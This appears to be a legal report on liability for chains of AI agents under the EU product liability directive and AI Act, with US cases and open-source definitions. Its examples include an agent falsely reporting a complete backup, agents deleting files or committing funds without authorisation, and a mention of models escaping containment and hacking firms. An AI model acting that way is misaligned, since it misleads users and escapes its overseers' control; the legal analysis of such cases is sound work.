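When several firms are liable for the same damage, joint and several liability lets the injured person claim the whole sum from any one of them. That firm then has to recover the others' shares. The injured person does not have to sue every firm in the chain or lose money because one of them is bankrupt, but she does need a valid claim against the firm she sues.

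### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. According to the European Parliament, it applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the old law still covers earlier products. A later substantial modification would probably bring an older product under the new rules, even if the change came from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning.

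Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). They may not give injured people more or less protection than it provides. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a person generally cannot rely on a directive alone against a private company.

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A, B and C are therefore all manufacturers. The text never mentions AI models, but a component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", that a firm builds into a product or connects to it. This seems broad enough to include a model.

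The manufacturer of the whole product is liable for a defective component if it integrated the component or consented to someone else doing so. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the other manufacturer's instructions. B and C could use that defence where accurate marks did harm only because of how A combined them.

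Liability is less clear when an orchestrator finds an agent for itself. The better reading is probably that A made the connection, through its own software. The directive's preamble supports this reading, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A could still argue that it never agreed to the agent becoming part of its product, because a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible.

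A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, so a manufacturer cannot defend a chain of agents merely by showing that each agent works well alone. Listing every conceivable side effect also does not make an unsafe product safe.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

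- Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. This includes lacking a logging function that the law requires.
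- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The claimant generally has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. That helps people who have never heard of the firms behind an agent, but the right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market.

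### Why the rejected applicant falls outside the directive

The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. It does not impose liability for financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. The applicant lost a chance at a job, so its rules on proof cannot help her.

She might have a claim if the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological illness. But she would also have to show that the assistant was unsafe, and the directive distinguishes safety from fitness for use. A hiring assistant that produces a poor shortlist looks more unfit for use than unsafe.

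The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 could have helped people bring claims based on fault, including for discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

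The applicant can still use national equality law or the General Data Protection Regulation. Under Article 82 of the regulation, people can claim compensation for damage from unlawful processing of their data, and each firm responsible for the same processing is liable for the entire damage. This rule is useful in a chain of agents, but she would first have to prove a breach and show what the lost chance was worth. It may be worth little if there were many good candidates.

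### A case inside the directive

Suppose the applicant also buys an assistant from Firm D to tidy the files on her home computer. D's orchestrator asks Firm E's agent to find duplicates and Firm F's agent to back everything up. E's agent wrongly marks her digitised family films as duplicates because some file names match. F's agent saves only the file names but reports a complete backup. The orchestrator then deletes the films without checking either report. Digitising the original reels again will cost €60,000.

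The directive covers this loss because the films were private data. She would have no claim if she could restore them from another copy at no cost. The directive also excludes data that the owner uses partly for work, so she could not claim for a film she had shown to clients.

Suppose a court finds all three products defective. D, E and F are then jointly and severally liable, and she can claim the whole €60,000 from D, the only one she has dealt with. How the firms divide the cost afterwards depends on national law. If they split responsibility 50%, 30% and 20%, D should bear €30,000, E €18,000 and F €12,000, but E is insolvent and pays nothing.

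| Rule for E's missing share | She receives | D bears | F bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint liability: each firm pays only its own share | €42,000 | €30,000 | €12,000 |
| Joint liability: D, which paid her, absorbs E's share | €60,000 | €48,000 | €12,000 |
| Joint liability: D and F divide E's share in the ratio 50 to 20 | €60,000 | €42,857 | €17,143 |
| Joint liability: D has waived its claim against F | €60,000 | €60,000 | €0 |

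The directive does not specify who pays an insolvent firm's share. Section 426 of the German Civil Code, for example, spreads it among the remaining debtors, as in the third row. The waiver in the last row is possible only if F was a small company when it put its software on the market. The European Union allows such waivers in order to encourage innovation by small software firms, and they do not affect what the injured person can claim.

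Joint liability is harder on F if D is the insolvent firm. The applicant could then claim all €60,000 from F, which was responsible for only a fifth of the damage. F could recover E's €18,000 but would still bear €42,000, or €24,000 if F and E divided D's share in proportion to their own. F's waiver agreement with D would not help, because it only stops D from claiming against F.

This is the main objection to joint liability, and for a small supplier it is serious. But somebody has to bear the loss when a firm cannot pay. It is fairer for F to bear that risk than the applicant, because F chose to do business with D and could have bought insurance or asked about D's finances, while the applicant did not know that D used suppliers.

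If all three firms were insolvent, joint liability would be useless. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases but do not have to. Yao thinks compulsory insurance or no-fault funds could fill gaps like this.

### Free and open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Software qualifies only if its source code is openly available and its licence allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it. Uploading it to a public repository is not in itself a commercial act, and supply by a non-profit organisation usually is not either. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or if it demands personal data and uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

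If E had built its agent on a model that volunteers published on these terms, and the model had caused the mistake, the applicant could still claim against E and D, but she could not claim against the volunteers under the directive. This seems reasonable, since D and E make money from the software and can test it first. If she had instead downloaded the entire assistant from volunteers and run it herself, nobody would be liable to her under the directive.

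The exclusion may not cover Lab L. If L is a company that gives its model away to attract customers for paid services, a court might decide that L supplied the model commercially. The directive treats products given away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial, but it does not address free models that promote a paid service.

### What American courts have decided

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The case concerned an assistant, made by the AI company Perplexity, that shops on Amazon for users with Amazon accounts. Amazon alleged that the assistant's requests resembled ordinary browsing and that Perplexity continued after several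 demands to stop, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

A district court had sided with Amazon in March. According to an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, the court distinguished between the user's consent and Amazon's authorisation, and found that Amazon had withdrawn its authorisation. The Ninth Circuit disagreed on the earlier question of who had accessed Amazon's computers. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had done so, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. It lifted the order against Perplexity and sent the case back to the district court.

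The ruling protects developers from only one kind of claim. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether a developer can be liable in tort for its agent's actions, or whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as having accessed a computer. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether D would have to pay for the deleted films.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned lawyers who used ChatGPT, filed judgments it had invented without checking them, and then kept defending them. In *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, filed in 2024 over a companion chatbot, the claimants also sued Google as a technology provider, which shows how a claim might reach further up the chain. Neither case involved agents from several firms.

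The law is even less settled for agents that act against everyone's wishes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken out of containment and hacked other companies, and Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer as to who is liable. Congress is drafting bills, including Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

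Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has prevented defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lawyers at the firm Jones Walker take a similar view in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), which discusses a Stanford paper arguing that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility.

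When several companies' agents interact, AB 316's wording probably removes the defence from all of the companies, although Srinivasan objects that it does not specify which one loses it. But the bill lacks a rule for dividing the loss between them. Srinivasan suggests three possible rules: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The third would suit both examples, because A and D wrote the rules under which other agents' reports led to harm. It could also be combined with joint liability, so that the injured person is paid first and the firms argue about the presumption afterwards.

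### Finding where the agent left its task

Yao proposes that courts examine the record of an agent's actions to find the step that did the harm and how it related to the user's instructions. A court would ask four questions about that step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded sub-goals or tool calls connect the goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
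4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally significant one, without asking for confirmation?

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he had not authorised it. Yao compares this with hiring an independent contractor, whose methods are generally not the client's responsibility. The developer or deployer may therefore be liable for letting the agent make large commitments without approval, although the man would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent free rein.

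Yao compares an agent that replaces the user's goal with another one to an employee who abandons work for a private errand, which lawyers call a frolic. The user would then owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

These comparisons omit that a human contractor who does damage can be sued, and that an employee who does damage while acting for their own purposes outside the job is personally liable. An AI agent has no money, so Yao transfers its liability to the developer. That may well be good policy, but the older rules do not require it. A developer could reply that the user chose to run a risky agent and benefited from it.

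The test gives a clear result for the deleted films. The goal of D's orchestrator was to tidy the files, and deletion was a means to it. But the deletion was irreversible and D's software did not ask for confirmation, so much of the responsibility would fall on D. The test is less useful for the rejected applicant, because no agent left its task. Only the fourth question reveals a problem, since nobody confirmed a decision that seriously affected her.

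Yao would also require developers to show users how uncertain an agent's advice is, check regularly that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. Courts could hold missing records against the firm that controlled the logging.

### Tracing fault through an agent's conduct

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts from a harder example, in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends and the agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents because they are not legal persons. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

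Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an agent's features as evidence about the people behind it. The agent's goals would stand in for their intent, what it could predict would stand in for their foresight, and its safeguards would stand in for the care they took. A court would then place the agents, users, deployers, fine-tuners and developers in a causal diagram and divide the blame among the people and firms.

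In the case of the films, a court could ask whether D rewarded its orchestrator for freeing disk space, and whether the orchestrator had data showing that the backup was far too small. It could also ask why deleted files did not go to a recoverable folder first. These questions would produce better evidence than asking whether anyone at D intended to delete family films.

The second of these indicators needs care, because a calculation by the software that data loss was likely does not show that anyone at D knew. It is good evidence that D could have built in a warning, but weak evidence that D deliberately took the risk. The method also depends on records from every firm. It would be most useful in negligence cases, since under strict liability the applicant would not have to prove D's state of mind.

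### The developers of the underlying models

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, Just Security, 2 December 2026) concluded that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Developers are hard to hold liable because a general-purpose model has no single task by which to judge it, whereas a file-tidying assistant that deletes the wrong files is clearly defective. If F's agent had falsely reported a backup because Lab M's model invented the result, M could say that everyone knows models make mistakes and that F should have checked.

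Under the EU directive, this gap would hurt D and F more than the applicant, because she could claim compensation from them even if the model was not defective. In a US negligence case, she might have to show which firm was careless, and a weak claim against the lab could leave her with only a small firm to sue.

The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable for everything the model does, even if it is an open model that someone else released. Lab L would then not be liable for B's copy. Lab M runs its own model, so on a literal reading M would be liable for what C's agent does with that model, even if the mistake was in C's instructions. The proposal would be simple to apply but could make the wrong firm pay unless M could recover the money from C.

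People who use an AI system can also know how often it makes mistakes. Lawfare argues that when a doctor uses an AI tool fully aware of its error rate, it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable. An employer is in much the same position if it knows its AI hiring assistant makes mistakes but still has nobody read the rejected CVs.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of people and AI agents, no legitimate way of dividing responsibility exists. Their theorem treats responsibility for an outcome as shares and sets four conditions:

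1. **Attributability:** only someone whose action affected the probability of the outcome can have a share.
2. **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome when they acted.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must reach a set minimum.
4. **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only where at least one person and one AI agent form a feedback loop. For example, a recruiter's choices might train A's orchestrator, whose rankings then influence the recruiter's next choices. The original hiring chain has no such loop, so the theorem does not apply to the applicant's rejection.

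Tibebu and Shemtaga measure two kinds of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1: how much an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two and call the lowest product in the loop Λ. They then derive that, for certain outcomes, nobody in the loop can have a probability above 1 − Λ of foreseeing them.

If the smallest loop has *n* members, the second condition limits their combined shares to *n* × (1 − Λ). The fourth condition requires a total of 1. The two conflict whenever

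Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

A loop of one recruiter and one orchestrator has a threshold of 0.5. If the orchestrator scores 0.8 and 0.75, Λ is 0.6 and each member's share of the responsibility can be at most 40%, so 20% belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga also describe a trading system with a three-member loop and a threshold of about 0.667. Responsibility in that loop can still be fully assigned at a Λ of 0.621, but at 0.70 a tenth of it has no owner. They checked the formula on 3,000 computer-generated groups, which tests whether it is consistent but not whether it describes real systems.

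They add that more transparency or auditing cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But under their definitions, transparency that gives a supervisor better insight into an agent's beliefs lowers that agent's autonomy score, which can bring the group back below the threshold.

The second condition is the weak point. If a driver speeds on an empty road, takes a 1% risk of hitting someone and then hits someone, the second condition limits his responsibility to 1% while the fourth requires 100%. The conditions therefore conflict even without any AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga rule out such cases below their threshold by assuming that the participants' probabilities of foresight add up to at least one. Courts, by contrast, hold the driver liable for the whole injury if he should have foreseen the danger, however unlikely the injury was.

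The model also includes only people and machines, not companies, so it can represent A's decision to count two marks as a rejection only through the actions of someone in the loop. An outsider whose decisions feed into the loop, such as an engineer at A who changes the scoring rule, can affect the outcome, but the proof assumes that nobody outside the loop can.

### Whether other forms of liability avoid the theorem

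Strict liability avoids the theorem by dropping the second condition. D would have to pay for the films because its defective product caused the loss, even if nobody at D had foreseen it. Some foresight may still matter, since the EU directive normally excuses a manufacturer if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. But this defence either defeats the whole claim or has no effect, so it does not limit the manufacturer's share.

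Joint liability avoids this problem differently. D, E and F can each owe the applicant 100% of her loss, so the amounts they owe her don't have to add up to 100%. They divide the loss among themselves later, under rules that need not follow what each firm could foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability as a precedent for the distributed accountability they think highly autonomous groups of agents will need.

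Company-wide liability treats everything that D's staff and software did as D's conduct. D can be liable as a company even if one engineer knew that the backup agent was unreliable, another knew that deletion was permanent, and neither knew enough to foresee the loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Pooling the members' foresight only raises the threshold in their result.

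All three approaches still require a causal link between the harm and someone who can pay. They would do little for the applicant when dozens of unrelated agents used up her interview slots, because no firm's product was clearly defective and each contributed very little.

The theorem is a reason not to limit each firm's payment to what it could foresee. Suppose D, E and F could have foreseen the loss of the films with probabilities of 40%, 25% and 15%. If their shares were capped at these percentages, the applicant would receive €48,000 and bear the other €12,000 herself, although she was the only one who had done nothing to cause the loss.

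## Which model releases count as open source and what the law excuses

Whether Lab L's model counts as open source affects several of its duties and part of its exposure under the product liability directive. The AI Act's test covers the licence, how the developer makes money and what the developer publishes. The definition from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, is stricter in most respects.

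### What a developer can publish and what a licence can forbid

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes openness as a spectrum, because a developer can publish some parts of its work and keep others to itself. The main parts are:

- the weights
- the architecture, meaning the design of the calculations that use the weights
- the code for running the model, and separately the code for preparing the data and training the model
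- the training data, or a description of it
- documentation, such as test results, known limitations and instructions for use

Firm B can use the weights, architecture and code for running L's model to fine-tune it and build its screening agent. Firm B still cannot find out which texts L used for training or how L filtered them.

The licence sets out what people may do with the published parts. It can forbid commercial use or redistribution, exclude companies with more than a certain number of users, or ban particular uses. It can also require anyone who passes on a modified version to keep the same terms.

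### The Open Source Initiative's definition

OSI released version 1.0 of its definition of open source AI on 28 October 2024, after two years of consultation. The definition requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system (InfoQ, *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI*, 2024). OSI applies the same requirements to a whole AI system, a model or a set of weights.

To make these freedoms practical, the developer has to publish what a skilled person would need to change the system. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, this includes the weights, the code that prepared the data, the training code and all the training data that the developer can legally share. OSI treats other data according to why the developer cannot pass it on:

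- If anyone can view the data online or buy it, the developer must say where.
- If nobody may share it, as with patient records, the developer must describe it in enough detail for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own records.

Some critics wanted OSI to require developers to release all their training data, because otherwise nobody can fully reproduce a model or check it for hidden problems. OSI replied that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since the law often lets developers train on data that they may not redistribute. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, OSI adds that the rule would disadvantage open-source developers relative to those who keep everything secret.

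OSI's position is reasonable for medical records, but it relies on developers to describe their data honestly. If L reported that most of its sample CVs came from people with unbroken careers, B would know to test how the model treats career breaks, but B could not check L's description against the data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) found the requirements on data sharing still contentious. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that OSI's director, Stefano Maffulli, called the definition "a starting point".

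Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. OSI says these results are not certifications, and all of these models are now old.

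### The EU's test

Article 53(2) of the AI Act sets the test for open-source models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies it. A release has to meet three conditions.

1. **Licence.** Anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The developer may verify users' identities for security if it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
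2. **No monetisation.** The developer may not charge for the model directly or indirectly. The Commission would disqualify a developer that charges businesses but not academics, or that offers the model only on its own website and makes money there from fees or advertisements. Requiring users' personal data also counts as monetisation unless the developer needs it strictly for security.
3. **Public information.** The developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The usage information must at least cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a builder needs to integrate it.

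This test does not require training code or training data. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025 and does not appear to have revised them since, although it says it will review them regularly. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 left Article 53(2) unchanged. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces these duties.

### Four hard cases

| Release | OSI's definition | The EU's test |
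|---|---|---|
| A free licence that excludes very large companies | Fails | Fails |
| A free licence that bans certain uses | Fails | Passes if the bans are proportionate safety measures |
| Free weights beside an optional paid service | Can pass | Passes, on the Commission's reading |
| Free weights with no account of the training data | Fails | Can pass, but the developer breaches a separate duty |

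The Commission lists a limit on monthly users among the terms that disqualify a licence, even if the limit is so high that only a handful of companies could reach it. If L's licence contained such a limit, L would owe B the full documentation, even though B is far too small to reach it.

**Banned uses.** OSI requires freedom to use a system for any purpose and leaves safety to governments. One paragraph of the Commission's guidelines allows no restrictions on use except those concerning attribution and the terms of redistribution, but a later one permits proportionate, objective restrictions where a use would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. The later paragraph should probably prevail because it is more specific. L could then forbid the use of its model to reject job applicants automatically. But a ban on training competing models should disqualify the licence,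 because it would protect L's business rather than the public.

Suppose L gives its weights away and also charges for running the model on its own computers. The Commission does not object to paid services if they are optional and the free version remains fully usable. *Recital 103*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is worded more strictly. It denies the exceptions to developers who monetise a component through "technical support or other services" related to it. A court could read this as covering L's hosted service, but the Commission's reading is more sensible because users can take the weights without paying L.

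If L released its model with no account of the training data, OSI would reject the release. L could still qualify for the EU's exception, because the three things it must publish to qualify do not include training data. It would still break the law, because every model provider must publish a summary of the training content, but it would remain exempt from other duties.

### Open-washing

Calling a model open source can improve a developer's reputation and now also lighten its duties. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) examines "open-washing", in which companies claim the benefits of openness while withholding important information about how they trained a model. The paper predates both the final AI Act and OSI's definition.

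Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed 40 text generators and six image generators that their developers presented as open. They rated each as open, partly open or closed on 14 dimensions, including training data, code, scientific papers, licensing and means of access. Many of the systems were open-weight at best, and developers were often secretive about their training and fine-tuning data.

They also described "release by blogpost", in which a company announces an open model with a table of favourable benchmark scores but publishes no scientific paper. The company gets the prestige of research without the scrutiny. For example, Meta introduced Llama 2 as the next generation of its "open source" language model, and news outlets repeated the label. The volunteers who tested Llama 2 against OSI's definition later found that it didn't qualify.

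Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that the AI Act would make the problem worse by giving "open source" legal value. If the licence alone decided whether a model counted as open source, a company could put an approved licence on its weights, which are the hardest part to interpret, and keep everything else secret. They compared this to fair trade coffee, where large companies adopted the label and weakened its standards.

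Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's warning proved partly right. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company cannot qualify if its licence limits user numbers or bans commercial use. But it can still qualify if it withholds its training code and publishes only a summary of its data, which is close to what they feared.

One survey proposes replacing the yes-or-no open-source label with a set of graded scores. A post about the survey in the OSI forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* argued that a single definition gives corporate lobbyists a "single pressure point". A reply objected that companies have spent decades claiming that partial openness is good enough, so open source needs a clear boundary.

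Both are right about different uses of the label. A firm like B that is choosing between models would learn more from 14 scores than from one label. A legislator has to decide whether a duty applies, so it eventually needs a yes or a no. It could still set a separate condition for each duty, for example by excusing developers from documenting their training data only if they have published that data.

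### How open newer models are

In February 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched the European Open Source AI Index, which replaced their earlier public ranking of more than 50 models. Its recent verdicts suggest that open-washing continues. In August 2025, the index called Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, the least open "open" assistant. In December 2025, it found that the Mistral 3 family, whose largest model has 675 billion parameters, filled a gap for powerful European models but set no new standard for openness.

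These verdicts cover individual products, so they do not show what share of leading models is open. But fuller openness is possible. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* names the Allen Institute for AI, the American research institute behind OLMo, as a developer of powerful, fully open-source models.

### The exception for open-source systems

The AI Act has three exceptions for open source, and L, A and a volunteer programmer could each qualify for a different one. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists them under four provisions, two of which concern model providers.

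Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. The exemption does not cover prohibited systems, systems with transparency duties under Article 50 (such as chatbots), or systems placed on the market or put into service as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act after the July amendments, has the same wording.

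The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception "surprisingly limited". If A published its entire hiring assistant under an open-source licence, it would still have the same high-risk duties. The exception would apply to an open-source agent that sorts holiday photographs, but the Act places no specific duties on such minimal-risk systems anyway.

A hobbyist who shares a weekend project may have a better defence, because a developer places a system on the market only if it supplies the system in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission points out that a company's free release can meet that condition.

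### The exception for suppliers of open components

Article 25(4), which requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, does not apply to those who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. If A's assistant uses an open-source library to extract text from PDF files, A does not need an agreement with the volunteers who maintain it. A also does not need one for a small open model that can only read dates, because the exception covers narrow models but not general-purpose ones.

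This exception does not cover L, because its model is general-purpose. Article 25(4) therefore still appears to require L and B to agree in writing on the information that B needs for its high-risk agent. However, if L qualifies for the separate exception in Article 53(2), it does not have to prepare documents for builders such as B, and may have none to hand over.

The two rules would be compatible if L owed nothing to builders in general but had to help a builder preparing a high-risk system. This reading would protect the rejected applicant better, but L might then face requests from thousands of firms it has never heard of. The planned guidelines on the value chain would be a good place to settle the question.

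### The exception for model providers

The exception in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) matters most to L. The European Commission's *Article 53* page and its Q&A on the guidelines give the following division.

| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Documents for downstream builders | Lifted | Applies |
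| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| A public summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Applies |

The Act still requires providers of open-source models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission explains that an open-source release may reveal little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

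The exception is mainly useful to providers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that models above 10^25 pose systemic risk, which would exclude them from the exception.

A developer that wrongly relies on the exception risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date.

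B can also report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 itself, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which has been open since July 2026 to firms that build on a model. B cannot complain about missing documents if L qualifies for the exception, but it can if L's licence excludes very large companies, because L then does not qualify and owes B the documents.

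### Why the exception ends at systemic risk

The Act's preamble justifies the exception on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already makes a model fairly transparent. Neither reason shows that a powerful model is safe. Publication lets other people examine the model, but it does not oblige anyone to test it for dangerous abilities or reduce the risks.

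Models with systemic risk can also do more harm. The Act's threshold for systemic risk is an amount of computing that suggests a model could significantly affect the EU market, through its reach or harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. An open licence does not make such harm less likely, so it would be odd for the licence to remove the duties meant to prevent it.

It is less obvious why the documentation duties also return. If openness makes a smaller model transparent, it should do the same for a larger one. The best explanation is probably that mistakes about a larger model do more harm, so the authorities want the developer's own records as well as what outsiders can work out.

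L could also lose the open-source exception after releasing its model. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. L could then write the missing documents, but it could not recall the copies that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Whether openness supplies the missing information

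The transparency argument can be tested by comparing what the lifted documents would contain with what an exempt developer must publish.

| Information in the lifted documents | What an exempt developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The architecture |
| Inputs, outputs and instructions for integration | The same information |
| Training process | Nothing |
| Results of the developer's tests | A description of capabilities and limitations, but not the results |
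| Origin and selection of the training data | Only a summary of the content |
| Computing resources and energy used | Nothing |

The argument is strong for information about how to use the model but weak for information about how the developer made it, because nobody can determine L's training process or choice of data from the weights.

B's ability to test the model is a weak reason for excusing only L from providing documentation. B could prepare 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the candidate took fourteen months out of work, and compare how the model rates the two CVs in each pair. B would learn more about the applicant's problem from this test than from a general document from L. But C could run the same test on Lab M's closed model through its interface, and M still has to provide documentation.

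Open weights help with testing because researchers can examine the model's internal calculations without asking L, and the copy they test will not change unexpectedly. Popular models may attract a lot of this testing, but B cannot count on it for a less popular model or for a use as specific as screening CVs.

The missing computing figure is a particular problem because L's right to the exception can depend on it. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. If L estimates 8 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. L does not have to keep the technical documentation that would help an official check the estimate. The AI Office can still demand the information, and L has to cooperate, but the office first needs a reason to ask.

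The argument fails completely for the duty to appoint an EU representative. If L is based outside the EU, the representative gives the AI Office someone to contact about L's compliance, which publishing the weights does not do.

A release that met OSI's definition would fill more of the gaps, because L would have to publish its training code and a detailed account of its data, though not necessarily its test results or energy use. The transparency argument is therefore much stronger for a model like OLMo than for one that meets only the EU's conditions. Legislators could still defend the exception on the Act's other ground, that open models help research and growth, because that reason does not depend on what the developer discloses about training.

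## What a developer can control before and after publishing a model

An open licence can reduce Lab L's legal duties, but it does not help L repair a fault. Suppose that a month after release, L discovers that its model often misreads dates and so finds career breaks that never happened. If Lab M found this fault in its closed model, it could correct the model one evening, and Firm C would be using the new version the next morning. L can only publish a corrected version with a warning. Firm B then has to notice the warning, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. L may not know that B exists, in which case it cannot alert B directly.

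### Five powers over a released model

A developer can restrict a model to approved users, which is a middle option between hosting it and publishing it. If those users reach the model through an interface, the developer keeps the same control as with any hosted model. If they download copies under a contract, the developer's control depends largely on whether they comply with the contract.

| Power | Hosted model | Copies for approved users | Published weights |
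|---|---|---|---|
| Watch use | Sees requests and replies | Sees what users agree to report | Sees only public traces, such as modified copies and forum posts |
| Block a user | Can close the account | Can end the contract, but not disable the copy | Cannot, though it may be able to sue over a breach of the licence |
| Correct a fault | Can update the model for everyone | Can require users to install an update | Can offer an update that users may ignore |
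| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Can demand that users delete their copies | Can remove only its own download page |
| Report incidents | Can use its own logs | Can use reports that the contract requires | Depends on outsiders to tell it |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI examples. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

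Hosting gives a developer less control than the table may suggest. Lab M, for example, sees C's requests but not what Firm A does with the answers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues also point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards if the provider lets them fine-tune it.

Some copies of a model also remain under someone's control after publication. B has all five powers over the copy it runs, and a cloud company that runs open models for customers has them over its own service. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can remove dangerous versions. But Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on use often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads it again.

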